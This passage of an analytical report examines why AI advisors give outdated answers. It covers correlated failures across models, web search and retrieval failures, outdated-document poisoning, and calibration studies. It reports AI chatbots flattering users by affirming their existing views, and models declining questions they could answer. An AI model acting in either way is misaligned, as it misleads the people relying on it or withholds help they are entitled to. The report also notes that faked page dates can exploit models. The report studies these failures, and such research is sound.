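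*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes an attempt to find such differences in advance, using a compression program to measure how much structure two models' texts have in common. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least in common had about half as much excess shared failure as the pairs with the most. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict shared failure by themselves. The link between shared structure and shared failure was fairly weak after allowing for meaning and ability, so this test could help an office choose between models but couldn't show that two models are independent.

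Similarity also has benefits. The AI traders in Ross and colleagues' market kept the price close to the true value when their shared information was accurate. When a developer corrects a widely used model, every office that switches to the new version gets the correction. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, caution against condemning shared algorithms by quick analogy with single-crop farming. They doubt, for example, that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that some people will be rejected everywhere.

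Warning of an attack is a different task, because one office noticing it can be enough. If ten independent offices each have a 20% chance of recognising an attack, the chance that at least one does is 89%. If all ten rely on the same assessment, that chance is only 20%. Independent offices would also produce more false alarms, and a correct dissenter still has to persuade someone, which the Israeli dissenters of 1973 failed to do.

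### Advisors that agree with their user

An AI advisor can also preserve a fixed conception by agreeing with the person who holds it. Developers train chatbots partly on how people rate the chatbots' answers, and people tend to like agreement. Researchers call the resulting behavior sycophancy. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports a finding that chatbots asked for advice are 49% more likely than people to affirm the user's existing view.

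Some agreement with users is reasonable, because a user's opinion can be evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) therefore compared how much a model's probability changes when the user holds an opinion and when a third party holds the same one. They found that models gave extra weight to the user's opinion on tasks such as predicting how a negotiation would end. This extra weight significantly increased errors for most models that already updated too much.

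Agreement can make users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to find the hidden rule, which was only that all three must be even. Participants stated a guess, and an AI agent running on GPT-5.1 supplied another example. Those who used the default chatbot became more confident, but 5.9% of them found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random examples.

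If someone guesses "even numbers that increase by two", the example 8, 10, 12 fits both the guess and the true rule, so it does not help distinguish them. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person will be misled if they think such examples are a fair sample. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a similar user, who does not know that the chatbot can be sycophantic. The number task is artificial, and its rule makes agreeable examples especially misleading. But examples chosen without regard to the person's guess worked better than examples chosen to contradict it, which led only 14.1% of people to the rule.

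An analyst could make the same mistake with an advisor's opinion. Suppose an analyst is 60% sure that an opponent is bluffing, and the advisor agrees. If the analyst expects the advisor to agree 90% of the time when the analyst is right and 10% of the time when the analyst is wrong, the analyst's confidence should rise to 93%. If the true rates are 95% and 80%, it should rise only to 64%.

Sycophancy can help when the user knows more than the model, because an agreeable advisor quickly drops its own outdated belief, but it is harmful when the user's belief is the outdated one. Sycophancy may be hardest to notice when the user and the model share a belief because they learned it from the same sources. Spiro found that the three models' biases varied across five subjects much as human forecasters' biases had before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. Five subjects are too few to establish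 a pattern, but it is plausible, as Spiro worries, that an advisor that confirms a common human error can act as a "bias lock", making people less likely to correct it.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction site with many skilled users, moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT's release. But they were also moving towards the true outcomes, and after accounting for that, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro measured, so it doesn't rule out a real influence. Less experienced users may also defer to chatbots more readily.

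### Scholars' and practitioners' views

Writers on intelligence disagree about whether AI will correct analysts' assumptions or reinforce them. In *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, Skiadas (2025) places the subject within research on analysts' cognitive biases and expects AI to improve analysis. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that agencies use AI to update assessments continuously and record the reasoning behind each one, which would also make their accuracy measurable. Continuous updating could have helped with Cuba in 1962, when the agencies received many small pieces of evidence but none seemed strong enough to reopen the estimate. But the result would depend on how much weight the model gave each report, and a model that discounted each report individually would repeat the agencies' error faster.

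The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can and Can't Do for US Intelligence* suggests that AI could keep older reports in use when staff move on, and that its ability to find patterns would have helped before the Iraq war. The first suggestion fits Israel's failure in 2023, when some officers who read the 2022 version of the Hamas plan did not know about the earlier one. Iraq is a less convincing example because analysts lacked good new reports and already relied too heavily on old ones, so a better search of the archive might have reinforced their mistake.

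Debora Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published by the CIA (2026), that AI may push analysts towards the most common interpretation, and that its confident wording may lead them to give it too much weight. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) describes the risk of echo chambers in which people and AI reinforce each other's biases, though its title implies that better design could help.

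CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* gives this concern some empirical support. All the models it tested were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France in a crisis than when advising Russia or China, which the paper attributes to training data. The results show that an office could consult several models and get the same slant from each. They don't prove that the models would misjudge what Russia will do, because the models were making recommendations, not forecasts.

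In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) takes a middle position. He expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts but not to end strategic surprise, because the necessary data are often missing or corrupted and people can still misread or politicise the data they have.

Pfaff recommends that agencies use several models alongside human judgment and require formal ways to dissent. Because different models so often make the same mistakes, human dissent is probably the more valuable part of this advice, especially if the dissenters read the evidence and form a view before they see the models' answers.

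## Tests of web search and retrieval

Retrieval can correct a stale prior by supplying news the model lacks, while asking a second AI model won't help if that model lacks the news too. But six steps have to work for retrieval to succeed. The model must start a search and write a useful query, and the search engine must rank a current page near the top. The model must then open the page, treat it as accurate and answer from it. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would work only about 74% of the time.

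### Deciding to search and wording the query

ChatGPT probably denied Maduro's capture because it never searched. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) measures how often models fail to search when they need to. The latest version reports August 2026 tests on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. Two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models could search up to twice per question, but the prompt didn't tell them to. They searched on 87.5% (GPT-5-mini) to 93.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the questions, and never answered correctly when they didn't search.

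Models may search less often in ordinary use than in tests. Words such as "currently" signal that a question needs fresh information, but a question about an unexpected invasion might not include any such words.

Overall accuracy was only 61% to 71%, so missed searches explain about a fifth to two-fifths of each model's errors. Annotators sorted a sample of the wrong answers that models gave after searching. For three of the models, they traced 39% to 45% of these errors to badly worded queries, 40% to 48% to outdated or otherwise poor sources, and only 11% to 16% to the model not using good evidence. The shares for the fourth model, GPT-5, add up to more than 100%, so they are unreliable.

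Kale also tested a system in which a program searched Google for every question, and the model summarised the titles and snippets (the short extracts shown under each result) of the top two results before answering. Accuracy rose by 19 to 25 points, to between 85% and 91%. Searching every time can explain at most 6 to 12.5 points of that gain, depending on the model. The rest must have come from different queries, a different search engine or the summaries. Kale compared two whole systems, so his results can't show how much each of these contributed.

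A query can be too vague about time. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that search Chinese law, where the year of a case determines which version of a statute applies. In one example, the same facts lead to opposite conclusions about probation under the 2009 and 2023 versions of an article. Existing agents rarely include a date in their queries. The researchers trained a small model on questions from several periods, rewarding it for correct answers, and it learned to include dates consistently.

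### Ranking the results

Even a good query can bring back the wrong page. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories in six languages, usually within a day of publication. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, one BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots found English pages that said 10% to 12%. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have exaggerated the problem for users in India.

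Search engines tend to favour new pages, which usually helps with stale priors but causes errors when the question is about the past. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a model with web search answered questions about recent versions of statutes much better than questions about older ones. The paper describes its overall evidence for a bias towards recent law as mixed.

The choice of search tool can matter more than the choice of model. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 144 difficult questions about fast-changing facts. The model answered 49% correctly without search and 70% with OpenAI's own search tool. With three other search tools it scored only 36% to 43%, worse than with no search. OpenAI may have trained the model to work with its own tool. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved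 with every tool, but it scored only 17% without search.

### Search results that models do not open

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, ran the most direct test of whether retrieval overcomes stale priors. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs:

- 62 new clauses in US drug labels
- 52 financial facts, such as quarterly revenue
- 47 athletes' transfers between clubs
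- 43 deaths
- 13 changes of senior company officers
- 8 changes in whether an authority classifies a chemical as causing cancer

The researchers recorded both the old and the current value of each fact so they could tell stale answers from other mistakes. Every prompt gave the date.

The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, with its own web search. It searched in all 1,747 trials, while the models Kale tested searched less consistently. Luna is newer, and the date in the prompt may also have helped. They then gave the same ten saved search results for each fact to seven model configurations (Luna and six based on open models). One result always led to a page with the right answer, and the models could choose whether to open it.

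Search raised every configuration's accuracy at judging whether a claim was true, from 46%–58% to 77%–94%, a gain of 27 to 42 percentage points. When the models had to supply the fact themselves, they were right 86% to 95% of the time. These figures exclude answers in which a model said it could not verify the fact.

Models often answered without opening any page, from 3% of trials for gpt-oss-120b to 76% for qwen3-8b, a much smaller model. Luna answered from snippets alone in 54% of trials with its own search but in 10% with the saved results, so the rate depends on the search tool as well as the model.

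Models gave stale answers more often when they had read less. With the saved results, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were stale, compared with 1.3% of answers for which the model opened a page and cited it. For sports, the open models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%, though the 2.1% is one stale answer out of 48.

In one case, the researchers gave Luna the date 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna made one search, limited to PayPal's own site, and got 18 results. It opened none of them, answered yes and cited an outdated article on the site. Its query had included Chriss's name, which probably favoured pages from his time in the job. A stale belief can therefore affect the wording of a query and help produce evidence that seems to confirm it.

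Leaving pages unopened was associated with stale answers but may not have caused them. The weakest model was among those that opened the fewest pages, so part of the gap may reflect ability. Snippets can also be enough to answer a simple question, as the results of Kale's Google program suggest. Relying on them is riskier when old and new pages appear together. In the sports searches, the snippets contained the new club for 72% of the players and the old club for 70%.

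A separate experiment gives better evidence that access to the full page matters. The researchers asked three open models whether each of 50 players who had changed clubs still played for the old one. The table shows how often each model wrongly said yes. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

| Model | No evidence | Ten search results | Full page placed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
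| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Placing the player's Wikipedia page in the prompt removed nearly all the errors of the two larger models. gemma-4-31b failed 14 times with search results, and it had not opened a page in any of those cases. qwen3-8b was much more likely to endorse the old club with search results than with no evidence. It may have given no verdict without evidence, then relied on an old snippet once it had search results.

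Walters and colleagues also studied how a model can still give the old answer when it has the right page. They used two methods to convert a model's internal state at each layer into a ranking of possible next words. The prompt contained a short list of supposed facts, one of which named the player's old club, followed by his current Wikipedia page. When qwen3-8b failed, the new club ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b. In gemma-4-31b, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

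Even in these failures, the page had some effect. In qwen3-8b, by one of the two methods, it raised the new club's score by an average of 3.4 points, compared with 9.5 when the model answered correctly. It lowered the old club's score by 2.4 points, compared with 7.4. The models had therefore processed the new information but given it too little weight. However, the prompt named the old club, so the models may have been following its list of supposed facts rather than their training. The researchers also did not alter the models' internal states to test whether those states caused the answers.

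The study has other limits. Luna, the only commercial model tested, is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, so larger models may behave differently. Sports transfers account for many of the worst results, and the study included too few facts about company officers and chemicals to conclude much about either. Most prompts also required a fixed form of answer. In a check without search, this requirement reduced how often Luna endorsed false claims by 17.5 points, so people who chat with it normally may see more errors.

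When questions asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A user who opens the cited page therefore has a good chance of catching a stale answer, although this would not have worked for PayPal, where the page was itself out of date.

### Believing the evidence and choosing between pages

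Models seldom reject a page outright in favour of their priors. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify the chatbots' 1,497 errors. Of these, 71.5% came from finding no relevant page or the wrong one. Another 8.2%, or about 1% of all answers, came from overriding the retrieved evidence. Gemini 3 Pro did this more than the other chatbots, in about one in 75 of its answers. Overriding accounted for 21% of its errors, compared with 6% to 10% for the others. This fits the reported cases in which Gemini treated real news as fiction in its reasoning.

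Hu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where the failures occur. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the model had found the necessary evidence. They then gave the model only the correct pages and, if it succeeded, added back the other pages it had retrieved. By this test, 89% of GPT-5.4's failures and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's involved a problem after retrieval. Problems with the query or the search contributed to 28% and 23% of failures, respectively.

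Differences between the questions probably explain much of the disagreement. Kale asked simple questions with a single answer, while Hu and colleagues took 64 of their 144 questions from a set whose writers had revised each one until leading models failed. The methods also differ, because Hu and colleagues allowed a failure to have several causes and tested a model's reading even when its search had failed. For a routine question, such as who holds an office, the main difficulty is probably finding a current page. Choosing between pages matters more when the question is complicated and the results disagree.

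Some other kinds of pages are more confusing than outdated ones. In a controlled version of the test, GPT-5.4-mini answered 71% of questions correctly from the right pages alone and 65% when the researchers added outdated ones. Accuracy fell to 56% when some of the extra pages answered a slightly different question, for instance by giving a US record instead of a world record. It fell to 34% when the researchers also added invented claims and old pages with new dates, and hid the web addresses.

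Models seem to judge pages largely by labels such as their dates and web domains. Swapping the dates of outdated and correct pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the domains of unreliable and correct pages lowered it by 23.6. Relying on these labels is reasonable when they are accurate, but anyone who can change a page's date can exploit that reliance.

### Outdated documents that override correct answers

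Retrieval can also turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. For *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. The researchers first asked each model about a case without giving it documents. If it gave the current answer, they asked again with one short document that stated the old guidance, and counted how often the answer became wrong.

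A document with a neutral heading and no instruction to trust it overturned 30% of correct medical answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% from Qwen2.5 7B. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Across four open models and all four subjects, the rates with such an instruction ranged from 17% for software to 91% for medicine. Larger models did no better overall. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers, apparently with the same instruction.

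The higher rates are partly due to the prompt, which also labelled the old guidance "most current". A model that follows an explicit instruction about a document with that label is doing what the user asked. The 30% and 37% are better estimates of how models treat an ordinary search result, but they come from two small models, about 50 questions each, and a single document with nothing to contradict it.

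When the document was up to date, the same six open models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions, including nearly all those they had first got wrong. But they also followed many outdated documents, so training a model to rely more on retrieved text would correct some stale priors and create new errors.

Whether retrieval improves accuracy depends on how often the model is right from memory and how many of the documents are outdated. Suppose a current document brings a model's accuracy to 98%, while an outdated one changes 35% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrects none of its mistakes. A model that is right 60% of the time from memory then gains from retrieval as long as fewer than about 64% of the documents are outdated. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the limit is about 8%.

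Real searches seem to do much more good than harm. Kale also tested facts from before the models' cutoffs. When GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to search, searching corrected about nine wrong answers for every right answer it made wrong.

### Dates and limits on validity

A document's date does not show whether it still applies. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models account for this, using 50 cases in which guidance was reversed. In each case, they showed a model the same old document twice and changed only the stated date of the question. The guidance was still valid on one date and had been replaced by the other. A perfect model would change its answer in all 50 cases.

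With dates alone, Qwen2.5 72B switched 6 times and Llama 3.1 70B switched 7 times. When the document also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen switched every time, and Llama switched 47 or 50 times depending on the format. Smaller models improved much less. An old date does not prove that anyone has changed the guidance, so a careful person without other information might also keep following it.

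This suggests that databases should record when each document was in force. Fan and colleagues built such a database for 16 Chinese statutes, and their software discards versions that did not apply on the date in question. *Asking For An Old Friend* also recommends this. The approach suits laws and drug labels because an authority announces each change. News articles rarely carry an end date, and nobody marks every old article about a president as superseded.

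Ranking newer documents higher takes fewer resources. Ahmed and colleagues gave their system one current and two outdated documents per question and sorted them by date as well as relevance. This reduced the rate at which correct answers became wrong by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and incorrect dates could push the outdated documents to the top.

Web pages often list the date they were first published, even if editors have updated the text since. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that has to exclude news from after a chosen date, so it uses a second model to read each result and judge it by its content instead of its listed date. Listed dates could also cause an advisor that needs the latest news to rank a freshly updated page too low.

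Hu and colleagues tested a similar remedy, in which a model reads each document and removes any that seem irrelevant or unreliable before another step writes the answer. When the documents included invented claims and showed their web addresses, filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43% to 58%. When the only problem was outdated pages, accuracy went from 65% to 63%, so filtering did not help with the kind of error most relevant to this report.

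### Opening pages and repeating the question

Walters and colleagues did not test an obvious response to their results, which is to require a model to open a page before it answers. Their experiment with the page already in the prompt suggests that this could help a lot with simple facts. But that experiment gave the model the right page, and a model choosing its own page could open an outdated one. If Luna had opened the PayPal article it cited, it would still have found the wrong name. A rule to open the newest relevant page, or two pages from different sites, might work better.

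When a model searches, long pages separate the question from the model's answer. Walters and colleagues tested whether repeating the question helps. They took 157 failed trials in which a model had to find the one outdated line in a short list of facts, and restated the whole prompt after each opened page. This corrected 41 trials (26%). The rate ranged from 1 of 22 for gemma-4-31b to 4 of 7 for the same model with reasoning switched on.

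Repeating the question takes little effort, so even this modest gain may justify it. But the researchers reran only the failures, so they could not see whether the change would make correct answers wrong. Some failures might also have disappeared in a rerun without the change.

Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a correction alongside a stored text that contained an outdated fact. The model used the correction more than 90% of the time when the correction named the question it answered, but only about 10% of the time when it gave a labelled value without naming the question. The model used false corrections that named the question almost as often as true ones that did.

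### Training that suppresses stored recall

A more radical remedy is to prevent the model from learning the old facts. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with labels such as PERSON184. Each name keeps the same label within a document but gets an unrelated one in other documents, so the model can learn how sentences and arguments work without learning who holds which office. In use, software replaces the names in the question and the documents with labels, then restores them in the answer.

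The researchers trained pairs of small models that differed only in this treatment. The altered models could recall almost no facts without documents, but they did better than the ordinary models when given passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The table gives results for models with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 35.7 | 44.9 | 26% |
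| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 52.8 | 63.4 | 20% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 6% |

The altered models also declined 17% to 20% of questions, compared with 10% to 13% for the ordinary ones, so some of the gain may come from attempting fewer hard questions.

In principle, this removes the stale prior. A model that never learned Maduro's name would have no reason to prefer it to a successor's. But it would also have no memory to check a bad document against, so it could be misled by an outdated page even more easily than the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested. It would also be useless whenever a search failed. The researchers did not test facts that had changed. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters and needed further training for each test, so it's uncertain whether the method would work for a general advisor.

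### The first hours of an event

Most of these experiments used facts that had changed weeks or months earlier. By August 2026, for example, Wikipedia had long since recorded the sports transfers from earlier in the year. Retrieval probably helps less in the first hours of an event.

An hour after soldiers capture a president, a huge number of web pages still name him as the head of state, and only a few mention the capture. A search engine has to find those few pages, some of which will be older pages with updated text, and rank them above well-established ones. A model that reads only snippets is likely to see several that support its old belief. A model is also less likely to search if nothing in the question suggests the situation has changed.

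Early reports are weaker evidence, too. Many repeat one news agency or one official statement, so ten of them are little better evidence than one. The details conflict and change as reporters learn more. Some publishers also block AI companies from their sites. Suzgun and colleagues found that the Claude and OpenAI chatbots cited the BBC in at most 0.2% of answers, and suggest this is partly because of restrictions on collecting its pages. A chatbot without access to the original report can find the information only after another outlet repeats it.

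Users are also more likely to get details wrong at this stage. When Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about recent news, such as who had published a figure, the accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

Even so, retrieval seems to work fairly well within a day. The best four of the six chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions about same-day news. The answer options helped, since removing them from one day's questions lowered accuracy across the chatbots by about 16 points, to roughly 71%. Many of the questions were also about new developments in familiar stories, and with search switched off the chatbots still got 51% to 61% of those from the US and Canada right. A sudden break with the past is harder, and none of these studies asked the same questions every hour after such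 an event, as researchers would need to do to find out how quickly retrieval catches up.

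## Tests of uncertainty statements

When a search fails or misses recent news, an AI advisor can warn the user that its answer may be out of date. The warning can be a general notice about the model's knowledge cutoff, a confidence level for one claim, or a remark that this kind of fact changes quickly. To be useful, it must appear more often on outdated answers than on current ones and change what the user does. Researchers have mostly tested whether warnings are accurate, and much less often whether users act on them.

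### Notices about the cutoff

A notice such as "my information ends in June 2024" is only as accurate as the date in it. Pęzik and colleagues list 23 models whose developers had stated a cutoff. When asked for their own cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer's, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. This is probably because people write about a model mainly after its release, so its training text describes older models with older cutoffs.

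Pęzik and colleagues told every model that it could reply "I don't know". For events after the last drop in each model's score, refusal rates ranged from 13% for a small Gemma model to 99% for GPT-4o. Models also declined questions about events that their training data should have covered. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of questions about February 2023 to December 2024, a period before its stated cutoff.

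Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, found an extreme case in which GPT-4's refusals barely indicated whether an answer had changed. They gave it 322 questions, 49% of which had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. It declined 95% of the questions whose answers had changed and 79% of the others. A refusal was therefore only 1.2 times as likely when the answer had changed, so it should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the answer changed from 49% to 53%.

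Encouraging a model to refuse when unsure can keep it from giving current information it has been provided. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an exploratory test in which the prompt encouraged a model to answer "unknown" when unsure. For each of 74 questions about facts that had changed, the model received the current statement and three unrelated ones. It answered 39 correctly and replied "unknown" to 34. When the old statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, it answered only nine correctly.

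Models give no warning that their answers to other questions may be out of date, because those questions do not look time-sensitive. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff. The model relied on older and less protective US standards, without indicating that they might be out of date.

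### Confidence in a single claim

A confidence level is more specific than a notice, but it has to be calibrated. To measure calibration, researchers often group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The average gap is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested how well models' confidence matched their accuracy in forecasting scientific advances after each model's cutoff. When asked whether a particular result would be achieved by a given date, six models were right about half the time, and all six were overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.31. For a model that is right half the time, errors of that size mean an average stated confidence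 of 66% to 81%.

Calibration was much better on some multiple-choice questions about events after the cutoff. When asked to pick the method behind an advance, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had calibration errors of only 0.03 and 0.02, though the other four models had errors of at least 0.2. Choosing a plausible method draws on general scientific knowledge, which goes out of date slowly. The models were about as poor at predicting whether an advance would happen for events before the cutoff, so a lack of recent information does not explain most of that failure.

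The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years. This could reflect a stale prior about the speed of science. But the researchers included only advances that had happened by March 2026, which excludes the slower-than-expected ones, so even a sensible forecaster's predictions would look too late.

Post-training seems to make calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions state less accurate confidence levels than base models, whatever the chat format. Nearly every AI advisor has had this training.

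Even a model that was perfectly calibrated at its cutoff would later be confident about some outdated facts, because its confidence reflects how well it learned a fact, and a well-learned fact can still change. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence could reveal such changes by asking six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters about heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and company owners.

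AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen outdated case than to a randomly chosen current one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Detectors based on the models' confidence or on signs of correctness had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57.

Elbadry and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that such methods cannot detect outdated facts at all. In their data, 31% of stale answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if confidence were unrelated to staleness. Confidence was therefore somewhat lower for stale answers, but a user who trusted confident answers would still accept many stale ones.

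The researchers did much better with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. They trained it on facts they knew had changed or stayed the same, and it scored 0.83 to 0.95 on facts it had not seen. A model can't have learned about changes that happened after its training, so the probe presumably relies on features associated with change, such as the type of office or how long someone had held it.

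Elbadry and colleagues instead argue that the probe detects what information each model contains. They asked two models identical questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The older model's probe gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, and the questions named a year, so the probes may have partly learned which years fell after their models' cutoffs. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models do not have.

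Detecting a conflict between two stored facts is harder still. Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to do this, and its AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.66 across four models.

Automatic warnings may also appear where readers need them least, on answers that already express doubt with phrases like "I'm not sure, but". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, re-examined 14 methods for finding or reducing errors. The detection methods flagged openly uncertain answers more often than they flagged confident errors.

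### How long a fact is likely to last

The type of fact might indicate that it has changed even if a model's confidence does not. Zhang and Choi proposed fact duration prediction (estimating how long a fact will stay true). They trained a small language model on records of how long facts in Wikidata had lasted. Its estimates were within three years of the true duration for 65% of changeable facts from real search queries, compared with 11% for a method that always guessed the average.

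They then lowered a question-answering system's confidence $c$ according to the time $m$ since its training:

$$c_m = c\times P(d\ge m)$$

Here $d$ is the duration of the fact, so the last term is the probability that the fact lasts at least as long as the gap.

Suppose people hold an office for four years on average, and a model is 90% sure who held it at its cutoff 18 months ago. If the chance of a change is the same every month, however long the holder has served, the probability of no change is $e^{-1.5/4}$, or about 69%, so the model's confidence that the same person still holds the office should drop to about 62%. Other assumptions give very different results.

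| Assumption about the office | Probability of no change in 18 months | Confidence, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance of change every month | 69% | 62% |
| Fixed four-year terms, start date unknown | 63% | 56% |
| Fixed term that began one year before the cutoff | 100% | 90% |
| Fixed term that began three years before the cutoff | 0% | 0% |

The last three rows assume that nobody leaves early or serves twice. Zhang and Choi's method ignores when the holder took office, so it gives the same result for the last two rows. It also needs the right cutoff. A model that dated its own cutoff two years too early would calculate a gap of 42 months and lower its confidence to 38%.

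The same estimate could make a model more likely to accept news. In the first worked example, a model with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a 1% suspicion of a simulation reached only 8% after a news report. If it started with a 31% chance that the office had changed hands, an equally strong report of a change would bring it to 98%. The higher starting estimate helps with ordinary successions but would do less for a report that foreign soldiers had captured a president, because such captures are rare however often presidents change.

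Zhang and Choi tested their method on systems trained on answers from 2018 and graded against answers from 2021. One system's accuracy had fallen from 36% to 17%, and the method cut its calibration error from 0.27 to 0.13. It cut the error from 0.43 to 0.24 for another system, which retrieved passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

Most of this gain came from lowering confidence overall. When the researchers subtracted the same total amount of confidence evenly across all questions, the errors fell to 0.18 and 0.26. With fact duration prediction, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones stayed at 0.77 for one system and rose from 0.63 to 0.65 for the other. The method therefore gave users a rough idea of how much to trust the system overall, but little help in identifying which answers to distrust.

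An estimate of whether a fact has changed may be more useful for deciding when to search. Zhang and Choi had a system consult a 2021 copy of Wikipedia only when a fact was at least 50% likely to have changed. It did so for 46% of questions and answered 20.5% correctly, compared with 19.6% for a system that always consulted the newer copy. The difference was about three questions, so the main benefit was fewer searches.

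### Changeable questions in newer tests

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues later tested whether language models can recognise on their own which questions have answers that change, using questions in seven languages (*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, 2025). On a scale where random guessing scores 0.64 and perfect sorting scores 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.81 and the best general model 0.88. A much smaller classifier trained for the task scored 0.91, so a developer could label changeable questions without running a large model.

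Knowing whether a question's answer changes over time did little to help predict whether a model had answered correctly. When Pletenev and colleagues added their classifier's verdict to ordinary measures of uncertainty, the best AUROC on six sets of questions changed by between -0.02 and +0.03. However, some reference answers in such sets are out of date. One still gives Beijing as the next host of the Winter Olympics. Grading against old answers marks outdated model answers as correct, so this test may understate the classifier's benefit.

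A warning would be more helpful if it gave a time scale. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into 12 classes by how soon their answers change, from within an hour to never. The best of six open models chose the right class 52% of the time and was within one class of it 79% of the time. The labels came from another language model, and human judges agreed with them 76% of the time, so some apparent errors may be reasonable answers.

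The models did much worse when the rate of change shifted. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games and then stays the same for years. For each question of this kind, Piryani and colleagues gave the best model two descriptions of the situation. It chose the right class 47% of the time for one description and 45% for the other, but got both right only 15% of the time. If the two results were independent, it would get both right 21% of the time, so the model apparently tended to keep its answer when the situation changed. This tendency is a serious weakness in a political crisis, when a fact that is normally stable for years can change overnight.

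Researchers also have to distinguish changes in fact from changes in wording. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measured how long different parts of Wikipedia articles lasted before an editor replaced them. The median was 46 days for opening sentences and over ten years for fact box entries. Editors often rewrite a sentence without changing the fact in it, so these figures would make many stable facts look short-lived.

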